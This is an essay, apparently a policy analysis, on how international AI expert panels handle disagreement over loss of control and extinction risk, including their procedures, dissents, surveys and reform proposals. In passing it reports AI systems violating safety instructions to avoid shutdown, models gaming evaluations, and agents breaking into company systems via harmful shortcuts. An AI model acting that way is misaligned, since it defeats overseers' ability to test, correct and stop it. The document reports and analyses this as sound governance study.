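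The group's preliminary report, in June 2022, recorded dissent properly, showing who objected, to what, and why. The report recommended further study of whether the virus could have come from a laboratory accident, which an earlier international mission to China had called "extremely unlikely." Fletcher (2022), in *New WHO Report Affirms Need to Study SARS-CoV2 Lab Leak Theory*, quotes a footnote naming three members who opposed such studies: Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Carlos Morel of Brazil and Yungui Yang of China. They saw no new scientific evidence against the mission's conclusion.

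Three years later, on 27 June 2025, the group published its full assessment, which gave readers much less information. According to a footnote in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), Dedkov, Yang and Sowath Ly of Cambodia had asked not to be listed as authors. Morel had made the same request and had resigned from the group on 13 June. The footnote gives no reasons, and 23 names remain on the list of authors.

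The footnote would look the same whether a member withdrew because of scientific doubts or to avoid trouble with an employer. Three of the four had objected to the laboratory hypothesis in 2022 and may still have objected to it. But Ly had not joined that dissent, and the new assessment contained other things a member might have rejected, such as its repeated complaints that China had withheld information. Readers also can't tell whether any of the four faced pressure at home. Yang worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, but other members with government jobs signed, including an assistant deputy minister in Saudi Arabia.

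The main text presents the group as having one opinion. It finds that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It finds no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus, and it concludes that a laboratory accident can be neither ruled out nor proved without more information. It does not say what the members disagreed about or how many of them doubted each conclusion.

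The assessment is much more open about the missing data. The group had no access to original raw data from any source. It lists what China had not provided:

- more than 500 genetic sequences from people who had COVID-19 early in the pandemic
- details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan and of where they came from
- staff health records and biosafety information from laboratories in the city.

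The group had also asked Germany and the United States for information. At the launch, the group's chair, the South African virologist Marietjie Venter, said the laboratory hypothesis "could not be investigated or excluded" (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025, *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2*).

Missing evidence and disagreement are different problems. Twenty-seven experts could all agree that they lacked the evidence to judge a laboratory accident, which would make "inconclusive" their consensus. They could also have all the evidence and still disagree about what it meant. Anyone who read only the assessment's conclusion would think that missing evidence was the group's only problem.

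The group's chair, Venter, and the WHO's Director-General acknowledged the dispute when they spoke to reporters. Venter said the group had not reached a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). The Director-General said he had expected that members would not agree on every point, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports. But the WHO (2025) thanked "each of the 27 members" in its press release and did not mention the missing names.

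American intelligence agencies recorded their disagreement on the same question more clearly, even though they are institutions rather than individuals. SAGO's assessment summarizes their findings. In 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought the virus had a natural origin, with low confidence. One favored a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. By 2023, the government had named the FBI and the Department of Energy as the agencies that favored a laboratory incident.

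Institutional representation can make disagreement easier to see, because each institution has its own position and expects others to report it. However, outsiders cannot see the disagreements within each agency. The agencies also kept most of their evidence secret, so the public knew how they were divided but could not judge which had the better argument.

### Dissents with a name and a reason

The US National Academies, private institutions that advise the federal government, let members of their expert committees publish signed dissents. The committees aim for consensus, and their members serve as individuals.

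In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, for example, most of the committee concluded that making cars smaller and lighter in the 1970s and 1980s had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths on American roads in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix under their own names that the relationship between fuel economy and safety was too complex and poorly understood to support that conclusion. The main text attributed the estimate to a majority of the committee, so readers could learn of the split without reading the appendix.

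Two members could dissent without resigning, and the majority did not have to weaken its finding to win their agreement. Lawmakers could read both arguments. On a disputed question such as the chance of losing control of AI, this is far more useful than a compromise that nobody on the panel fully believes.

Signed dissents have their own problems. They can make two people look as important as the rest of the committee combined, particularly in news coverage that gives each side equal space. A company or other outside interest that could never win over half of a panel might find one member willing to put its case in an official publication. A junior member who shares the dissenters' doubts may not want to sign, for the same reasons that discourage her from speaking up in a meeting.

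### Probabilities without names

In an anonymous survey, each member privately estimates the probability of a clearly defined event by a given date, and the panel publishes all the answers. Members don't have to sign anything or negotiate wording, and a member with an unusual opinion doesn't have to defend it in front of a powerful chair.

The panel should publish more than an average. Suppose the median estimate of a 40-member panel is 5%. All 40 members may have answered 5%, or two may have answered 5% while 19 answered 0.1% and 19 answered 50%. In the second case, the panel would be deeply divided and almost nobody on it would believe the published figure.

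Surveys are also sensitive to wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different groups different questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the chance that advances in AI would cause this, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and were influenced by how the question described the danger.

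Anonymity also has drawbacks. Members don't have to explain an estimate that nobody can trace to them, and someone with a stake in the result can exaggerate without risking her reputation. On a panel of 40 well-known people, colleagues may still guess who gave an estimate of 90%.

A survey that asks panel members for probabilities is easier to answer for members who serve as individuals than for delegates. A delegate's government may have no official probability of human extinction from AI, and several ministries would have to agree on one before she could give it. She could give her own estimate instead, but then she would be answering in a personal capacity.

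## What have the AI panels said about loss of control and extinction?

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN AI Panel has given its own probability that people will lose control of AI or that AI will cause human extinction. Both treat loss of control as a real possibility. Since its interim edition, the Safety Report has also described how much experts disagree. The UN AI Panel left this disagreement out of its July 2026 report but included it in the brief it published that September.

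### From "implausible" to "likely"

Bengio and his writers published the interim edition of the Safety Report in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. The interim edition defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. It reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind, because their capabilities were too limited.

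Experts disagreed about how likely future AI systems were to cause a loss of control. Some thought it was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others considered it unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention anyway. According to the panel, the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood, or for predicting when AI would have the necessary capabilities.

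Policymakers could learn a good deal from this short passage, but not how many experts held each view. The same wording would fit whether nine in ten experts thought loss of control implausible or nine in ten thought it likely.

The interim edition also recorded a differing view from Ireland's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, who worried that the language might make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The nominee objected to the tone, not to any particular estimate of the danger. The chair kept the text, and readers could see who had objected and why.

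The January 2025 edition redefined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It added that some experts gave credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalization or extinction of humanity. It still described three positions on the likelihood, but the middle one changed from a "low-likelihood" risk in the 2024 edition to a "modest-likelihood" one. Neither edition gave a count of opinions, so it is hard to tell whether experts had become more worried or only the wording had changed.

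The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members of the upper house of the British Parliament, quoted the Safety Report's finding that some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the capabilities needed to undermine oversight. It also cited the UK AI Security Institute, which found in December 2025 that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The Library added that experts disagree about "when, if ever," active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, will become a significant risk. In a passive loss of control, people gradually stop supervising the systems.

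The current edition of the Safety Report, published in February 2026, still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts' opinions on the likelihood of a loss of control still varied greatly.

The 2026 report also states that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before releasing a model. This weakens the reassurance about current systems, because that reassurance depends partly on tests of their capabilities.

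### What the UN panel agreed in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in the executive summary of its July report that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members did not define "catastrophic". Their first example was people with little expertise misusing AI for purposes such as fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. On control, they found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and noted that in laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

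Members could have agreed to this warning whether they had in mind mass death or a cyberattack that caused very large financial losses. That may have made the warning easier to adopt, but it also makes it harder to tell how severe a harm they meant.

The members returned to loss of control in three later parts of the report:

- In the section on measuring AI's capabilities, they described deception by AI models as a threat to safety tests and as relevant to loss-of-control scenarios.
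- In the section on AI agents, they wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this adequately.
- In the section on security, they listed loss of control as a prominent alignment risk, along with bias, deception and sycophancy (an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

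In its section on agents, the panel also noted that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect AI that helps to build better AI to speed up progress. The panel concluded that this would make a loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control "systems that might eventually outsmart humans".

The panel clearly explained why the risk might rise, but not how high it is. A risk could grow significantly by rising from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 5% to 20%. The panel also did not repeat the Safety Report's judgment that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, so readers have no starting point for measuring the growth.

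The report's findings do not mention human extinction. Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence come up only in a sentence about how the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed.

In the report, the members explicitly connected deception by AI systems to loss of control, although Jerome Glenn had predicted in his slides from May that it would mention deception but not loss of control. They discussed the connection briefly and did not go nearly as far as extinction. Members who were wary of hypothetical risks might have insisted on this restraint, but so might members who thought that the evidence went no further.

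### Disagreement about productivity, but not about control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as documenting scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements, and in its July report it did this well for the economy. The members noted that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude". Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital) over ten years. Others expect it to raise GDP by 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

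The panel also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and experienced forecasters. Their median estimate was that by 2030 AI would be adding about 1.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. According to the panel, the experts disagreed mostly about how labor markets would absorb AI, not how fast AI would advance.

The UN panel's report does not describe disagreement about loss of control in this way. It does not mention that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, although the Safety Report had said so in three successive editions. The panel did cite the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for its account of alignment problems and for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers have to act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

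The panel also leaves loss of control out of its list of evidence gaps, seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include AI's effects on jobs, its use by non-state actors to develop biological or chemical weapons, and its environmental harms, including electronic waste. The panel called the list examples, so the omission doesn't mean that the members considered the evidence settled. It is still strange, because elsewhere in the report they call keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem.

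The only sign that members may have disagreed about loss of control is the disclaimer at the front, which covers everything in the report. Besides claiming a "broad consensus", the members affirm in it their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". (They presumably meant "unanimous".)

Such a general disclaimer makes each sentence less informative, because it applies equally to the well-documented finding that AI works poorly in most of the world's languages and to the possibility of catastrophe. Readers can't tell whether all 40 members accepted the warning about catastrophic outcomes or a dozen doubted it, or whether any doubters thought it alarmist or too weak.

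### What changed in September

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is about AI agents that broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing each step. This happened during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. The summary on the brief's page calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of "one possible route" to losing control.

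The panel wrote in the brief that some experts consider outcomes such as human marginalization or extinction plausible, while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that there is no reliable estimate of how likely they are. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the passage.

This is more candid than the July report because it includes the worst outcome and the disagreement among experts about it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly call it either "plausible" or "highly unlikely", so some members of the two groups may be closer in their views than the sentence suggests. The sentence also doesn't show how far apart the most and least worried experts are, and because it refers to experts in general, it doesn't show how the panel's own 40 members divide.

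The most worried experts in the UN brief find extinction "plausible", while the Safety Report's most worried group considered a loss of control "likely". The UN brief's wording seems milder, but it describes a different event. People could lose control of an AI system and survive, so an expert might hold both views.

The two bodies also define loss of control differently. According to its press release, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts any case in which people can't reliably direct or stop an autonomous AI system. Since 2025, the Safety Report's definition has also required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Agents that ignored their operators for a weekend and were then shut down might meet the UN panel's definition but would not meet the Safety Report's. A government that compared the warnings without noticing this could mistake a difference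 in definition for a disagreement about the danger.

The panel partly deals with this problem by referring to "severe" loss of control when it discusses the future. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is sound, because the lack of an estimate does not mean the risk is low. Similarly, people stopped the agents this time, but that is only weak evidence that they could stop more capable ones.

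| Publication | Control of current systems | Experts' views on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, May 2024 | No significant risk of losing control | Loss of control is implausible, unlikely but severe, or likely |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | The systems lack the necessary capabilities | Loss of control is implausible, modestly likely or likely |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | The systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving | Opinions on loss of control vary greatly |
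| UN AI Panel, July 2026 | Reliable methods of control are lacking for highly autonomous systems | Not described |
| UN AI Panel, September 2026 | Stopping one incident does not show that control will last | Extinction is plausible or highly unlikely |

The UN panel's press release is blunter than its summary of the brief. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one incident, even with the other research the panel reviewed. It is unclear whether all 40 members agreed to the press release. Many journalists and officials will read only the press release, so they may miss most of the brief's careful qualifications.

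### What members say for themselves

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can say more in public than they agreed in the panel's report. The panel's press release for the July report (2026) included statements from both co-chairs. One of them, Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The report's findings do not mention a risk to the human species.

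Bengio's statement is closer to the report. The members had agreed that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio said that, as AI becomes more capable, science cannot rule out that it will do catastrophic damage, either by itself or in the hands of malicious people. His claim is considerably stronger, because an agent can violate an instruction without hurting anyone, but he did not say that a catastrophe was likely.

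Both statements appeared under the co-chairs' own names, but in a press release from the panel, so a reader could easily mistake Ressa's remark about the species for a finding by 40 scientists.

Members can also sound milder in public than their critics might expect. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, a Hürriyet Daily News article based on reporting by the news agency AFP, describes an event in New York on 21 September, the day the panel released its brief. AFP had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people developing AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joëlle Barral, the panel member who works for Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

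Barral's employer would benefit if people worried less about AI, so some readers will discount her answer. But many scientists without ties to industry would share her preference for evidence over fear. Not everyone who has worked at Google DeepMind agrees with her. A research engineer who had left the company in July said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI.

At the same event, Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as either existential or unimportant, when the truth is "far more nuanced". She may have believed in both July and September that the danger was serious but the debate too polarized. A newspaper that quoted only one of her remarks would mislead readers about her position.

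Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The brief treats the subject in almost exactly this way. Although he has often warned about catastrophic risk, here he went no further than the text his colleagues had accepted.

The co-chairs serve in a personal capacity, so no government or company had to approve what they said about the species or about catastrophic harm. But only three of the 40 members appear in AFP's account, including the two co-chairs, so we can't tell from it what the other 37 think about extinction.

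### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum, who had questioned the panel's independence in July, criticized the brief in October with Petter Ericson. They argue that by picking an incident that involved AI agents and presenting it as a sign of future loss of control, the panel wrongly framed a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct as a new technical mystery. In their view, the system did not malfunction, because agents can be expected to take harmful shortcuts when a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules.

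Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. They think the panel's statement that "agent activity" had caused a piece of software to fail moves the blame from the company to the model. The panel also explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behavior, without implying a humanlike mind. But it later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reasonably complain that this goes beyond shorthand and gives the agents a motive.

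They are less convincing when they present corporate misconduct as an alternative to misalignment, because a system that takes harmful shortcuts to a poorly specified goal is a standard example of misalignment. A company can be responsible for building such a system, but investigators would still need to understand why the system failed, just as they would need to understand why a car's brakes failed even if the manufacturer was responsible.

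Tucker and colleagues argue similarly about catastrophic risk. They think the panel justified concern about AI models by claiming that no reliable estimate exists, when companies' liability for misconduct would have been reason enough to act. A government could regulate on that basis without relying on a disputed story about extinction.

Liability is attractive for ordinary harms because companies that have to pay for break-ins have an incentive to prevent them, whatever they believe about superintelligence. But it works poorly for catastrophic risk. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability for a disaster costing a hundred times its value would deter it no more than liability for one that bankrupted it, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. The panel had discussed liability in the brief and raised part of this problem. In the passage that Tucker and colleagues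 quote, the panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity pay some of its costs, but says that advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover.

Salvaggio traces a similar tendency to the July report's definition of AI. In 2019, the OECD defined AI systems as working toward "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes AI systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy, but the UN panel's definition leaves out both objectives and design. Salvaggio sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in this wording and argues that such warnings act as "free advertising" for AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful.

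But the most important change, by Salvaggio's own account, came from the OECD, three years before the UN panel published anything. And a warning that AI agents could escape human control can be true even if it helps a company's marketing. The Byline Times investigation into the panel's donors raises the same difficulty, since a donor's interest in a warning is not evidence that the warning is false.

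### Does the panel neglect present harms?

The criticism that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI prioritizes catastrophic risk over present harms fits the September brief better than the July report. The July report has a few short passages on loss of control and much more on harms that are already happening, including sexualized deepfakes made from images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries. A separate box covers deaths linked to chatbots that encouraged users' suicidal thoughts.

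The brief does concentrate on loss of control, as its subject would suggest, and the panel chose that subject itself. In July the panel had named topics for future briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and the legal system, but not loss of control. The list was not meant to be complete, and the panel had said it would write about pressing issues as they arose. Still, a critic could fairly ask why an incident involving AI agents was more pressing than the abuse of children, which the panel had already documented.

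On its page about the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives some reasons for choosing the incident: AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. These are good reasons for an international panel to examine the subject, though they would also apply to online child abuse.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not recommend policies, which helps to explain why it did not demand that anyone hold OpenAI liable. It instead described how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks, and left the choice of policy to governments. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said in its press release that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already relied on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but that such practices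 might not be enough as AI agents become more capable.

The panel wrote that its July report was meant to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and that it covered only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. This explains why the report is selective, but not why the panel described experts' disagreement about productivity and left out their disagreement about control.

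### Could the panel be understating the danger?

Someone who shares the fears Coxon described would object to the panel's work for the opposite reason. If many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone within a few years, a report that never mentions extinction leaves out the most important thing a government might want to know. The brief does mention extinction but immediately adds that no reliable estimate is available, and a busy minister may take this to mean there is nothing to discuss.

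The panel is right that nobody has a reliable estimate, because there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction from which to calculate a frequency. But unreliable estimates can still be informative if readers know they are unreliable. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found medians of 5% and 10%. Even if neither number is right, the survey shows at least that concern about extinction is not confined to a handful of activists.

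The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's decision to leave out estimates for extinction is harder to defend given how it treated economic forecasts. The survey it reported on productivity in 2030 also collected opinions about a future without close precedents. The panel warned that changes in a few assumptions could move such forecasts substantially, and published the figures anyway. Economists can check in 2030 whether the productivity forecasts were right and learn from their mistakes, while nobody will ever be able to do this for a forecast that humanity dies out. The panel should therefore have labelled the extinction estimates as much weaker, but it still should have included them.

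If the panel published numerical estimates, newspapers would probably quote one number and ignore the range around it, and people who thought the number too high or too low would accuse the panel of bias. Governments worry about AI for different reasons, and some already suspect the panel of dwelling on its risks. But the phrase "highly unlikely" doesn't avoid the problem, because readers will take it to mean very different numbers.

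## Can one design give experts freedom and governments a stake?

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could do both jobs well, and proposed two separate reports. The paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In April 2025, three researchers linked to the Oxford initiative proposed a single UN body in which experts would write and governments would review. Robert Trager worked on both papers. The UN adopted neither plan, though its panel has features of each.

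### Two reports for two jobs

Pouget and colleagues started from conflicting goals. A report only on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader report would satisfy those countries but give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as Britain and the United States might fear that it diluted the discussion of risk. Relying on peer-reviewed research would exclude much of the newest evidence, some of which companies keep private. Scientists who work without governments can move quickly, but governments may not accept what they write.

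The paper therefore proposed that the UN handle the political work, with governments and scientists jointly producing a wide-ranging report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, much as they do at the IPCC. A different organization would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent academics would control its text, and policymakers would have only a limited say, for example by endorsing the list of questions.

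The two reports would also differ on vetoes. The paper sets no voting rule for the UN report, but that report is modeled on the IPCC, where a single government can block a sentence. No government could block a sentence in the yearly report. The independent academics would be mainly responsible for assessing loss of control over AI because, as the paper reasonably argues, forecasts and scenarios are easy to politicize when governments help draft them.

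Pouget and colleagues wanted the reports to be loosely connected. The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence for its own, and the two could share some advisers or staff. But the academics should not have to wait for the UN before publishing, or be pressured to make their findings match the UN's. The UN should not rely on the yearly report alone, because governments that felt left out of it might then reject both.

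The design's weak point is that the UN's political report might never appear. The paper concedes that copying the IPCC may be too ambitious, since later bodies have not gained the same traction and intergovernmental institutions are increasingly gridlocked. If the UN report stalled, the design would still give experts freedom but would not give governments a stake.

The yearly report also needed a permanent home, and none of the three candidates was strong on every count. The network of national AI safety institutes included too few countries. The OECD had the best record of producing such reports but did not include China. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental federation of scientific organizations, was the most independent but depended on funding for individual projects. The International AI Safety Report, which the paper wanted to see continued, still has no permanent home.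 (One of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had been a writer on it.)

### A council that can add footnotes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) provides for both expert freedom and a government stake in one institution, but through different people. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report. Members could not be current employees of a government or company, or earn significant consulting income from one, but former employees could join. Four working groups would send the committee material every six months, and the group on capabilities and risks would cover loss of control.

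Under the Oxford plan, the General Assembly would elect 40 states to an Advisory Council for three-year terms. Council members would openly represent their governments and take no part in the drafting. The UN's draft at the time also had an elected committee of 40, but its members would have served in a personal capacity.

The council would have four powers:

- It would approve the list of experts that the UN Secretary-General proposed.
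- Any one government could add a footnote to the report to record its dissent.
- Two-thirds of the council could change the experts' wording.
- Two-thirds could approve the finished report if the council failed to reach consensus.

If all 40 governments voted, a two-thirds majority would be 27. A single government could therefore object to a sentence in a public footnote but could not remove the sentence. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. They chose a vote over the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because it is faster, and the council would have to finish every year in time for the Global Dialogue.

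The two-thirds rule protects the experts' wording much better than it protects the report as a whole. If 14 governments withheld their approval, the report would get only 26 votes, and the proposal does not explain what would happen to it then. A group of 14 could therefore demand a softer sentence in exchange for its support. Requiring the report to come out on a fixed date, approved or not, with the vote printed inside, would remove most of this leverage.

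The proposal also gives the experts some protection. Each working group would publish its report as a preliminary draft as soon as its members agreed on it. Anyone could then compare the experts' draft with the version the council approved.

### What the UN chose instead

The UN AI Panel resembles the Oxford plan in its yearly timetable and in how its members got their seats. But no council of governments reviews the panel's text, so there are no government footnotes. The members also have to disclose ties to industry rather than give them up.

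The panel is further from the Carnegie and Oxford paper, which had advised against a report written by scientists alone under the UN's name. Pouget and colleagues warned that such a report could dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. But they added that a UN scientific report would probably be the best choice if the world could have only one.

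Their warning about dilution partly came true in the July report, which covered loss of control in only a few short passages. But the September brief showed that a UN body can be quick and specific about advanced AI when its members choose the subject. Independent scientists have now written two assessments of AI, but governments have not helped to write any scientific report on it.

### Rules the panel could still write

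The panel can do a good deal without asking the General Assembly for a new design. In July, Tucker and colleagues proposed five reforms and sorted them by who would have to act. Three are up to the panel:

1. Publish a method that explains how members assess evidence, choose priorities, define consensus and handle minority views.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation and replies to expert feedback.
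3. Present competing scientific positions where there is no consensus, and state how strong the evidence for each one is.

The other two depend on member states and the UN secretariat. They should publish panel members' itemized declarations of interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a standing committee with rules for recusal. They should also pool donors' money and put a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

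The panel already has a fuller method for handling disagreement than the one described in its July report. Bengio told the General Assembly briefing in June, according to the United Nations transcript, that members meeting in Madrid in April had asked what would happen if one of them strongly objected to a conclusion. They agreed that each member would review the whole text once it was finished and either sign off or have their disagreement stated at the end of the report. No member asked for a disagreement to be stated. Bengio added that "no one can actually veto" what most of the members think.

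This procedure is sensible and partly answers the critics, but the absence of dissents is weak evidence that the members agreed. The report carried a disclaimer that no member had to endorse every point, so a member who doubted one sentence had little reason to object formally. Bengio also spoke of including statements that a "sufficient majority" supported, but he gave no number. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered that part of the question.

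Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said at the same briefing that the panel guards against conflicts of interest by having members continually update their disclosures, applying confidentiality arrangements, and strictly limiting who can attend meetings or see documents. The panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy, even after the Byline Times investigation in September.

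The EU's AI panel has less choice about its procedures than the UN AI Panel. *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), part of the EU regulation on its panel, requires the experts to adopt written rules, including rules on voting, and to review them at least every two years. The UN AI Panel's leaders have no such instructions. Oweke thinks the decisions they make before the first full annual report, due in 2027, will determine whether the panel can command authority.

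Writing down the sign-off procedure and the size of a "sufficient majority" would take little time once the members had agreed on the number. Detailed records of deliberation are riskier, because experts may speak less freely when they expect publication, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee did. A summary of the arguments and the number of members on each side, without names, would give readers most of what they need.

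Some gifts are hard to pool, because a country that lends a building and staff for a week can't put them into a common fund. Bengio told the Assembly that meeting in person had been vital and asked governments to keep paying for such retreats. Spain is one of the panel's donors and the retreat took place in Madrid, but readers cannot tell what Spain paid for. The panel could at least publish what each host provided.

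A firewall would also have a drawback, because members would have to do more of the writing or find other help if the secretariat's staff could not help with drafts. Most members attended two or three meetings a week without pay, on top of their regular jobs. The panel could keep the staff but let its members hire and dismiss those who work on the text, which would give the UN's digital office less influence over those staff.

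### One sentence, four procedures

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Current methods may not keep advanced AI under human control." The wording is invented, but Ressa told reporters at the July launch that "control is not guaranteed", according to the UN transcript. Suppose also that most experts accept the sentence, a few find it alarmist, and several governments fear it will be used to justify regulating their companies.

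| Design | Who can weaken the sentence? | Where do objections appear? | What has a government committed to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals by broad consensus | Enough members to prevent a consensus | At the end of the report, if a member insists | Nothing |
| A chair with advisers | The chair | In a footnote or appendix, if a nominee insists | Nothing, even if its nominee raised no objection |
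| Experts with government footnotes | 27 of 40 governments, or 14 that threaten to withhold approval | In footnotes that name the country | Council members that vote yes without a footnote have accepted the sentence |
| Line-by-line approval | Any delegation | Mostly in records of the meeting, occasionally in a footnote | Every government present has agreed to the published wording |

On the UN AI Panel, one of seven working groups would draft the sentence. All 40 members could read the draft and attend the group's meetings. When time was short, a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, could change it. A skeptical member would have several chances to suggest a milder verb, and tired colleagues might agree. The July report's phrase "no scientific guarantees" is the kind of wording this process can produce. It is easier to accept than a statement that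 control may fail, because it is only about what scientists can prove.

Readers of such a text see the least that the members would accept, but not how much further most of them would have gone. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that every statement had survived a demanding negotiation, and that even this minimum was alarming. This is a fair defense of a cautious sentence, since a warning that 40 very different people were willing to publish is hard to dismiss. But she also called the report "the minimum we all agree on", while its disclaimer describes only broad agreement. A published count of the members who supported the sentence would show which description is right.

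The sentence would not bind governments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm on the day of the launch. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, but carrying the warning did not commit the Chinese government to agreeing with him.

Under the International AI Safety Report's procedure, the sentence would probably stay as the writers drafted it if Bengio, the chair, thought it was right. The worry is that so much depends on one person. A chair could keep the sentence against good objections if they overestimated the danger, or remove it if they underestimated the danger.

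The best reply is that everyone knows the chair is responsible, so if he ignores a strong objection, he risks his own reputation and can't blame a committee. Readers can also compare his report with the UN AI Panel's, but this check is weaker while he co-chairs that panel too.

Under the Oxford plan, the working group on capabilities and risks would publish the sentence in a preliminary draft before any government voted on it. The expert committee would then decide whether to repeat it in the annual report. Both groups would be expected to include every credible position, so the sentence might appear beside the argument that it is alarmist. A government that still objected could add a footnote, and its own scientists and journalists could ask it for reasons.

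But 27 governments could also rewrite the sentence, which is a serious flaw. IPCC delegates have to keep their summary consistent with the chapters that the scientists wrote. The Oxford proposal has no such rule, so a large enough majority could replace a true statement with a false one and publish it in the experts' report. Morse and colleagues could reply that 27 governments will rarely agree on a change, and that the General Assembly also requires two-thirds for its most important decisions. A two-thirds vote is a good way to settle what governments want, but it can't show whether a method for controlling AI works. The council could give up the power to amend and keep the footnotes, which would still let each government record its position.

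The sentence would be hardest to preserve under line-by-line approval. A delegation might propose saying instead that current methods "would benefit from further research", or that they may not control "some experimental systems". The authors could reject changes that contradicted their chapters, but both of these statements are true, so they could not reject them on that ground. Pouget and colleagues, who favor this kind of process for the UN, acknowledge that political interests are especially likely to dilute findings about uncertain future scenarios. The process is also so slow that the "current methods" would be out of date by the time delegates agreed on the wording.

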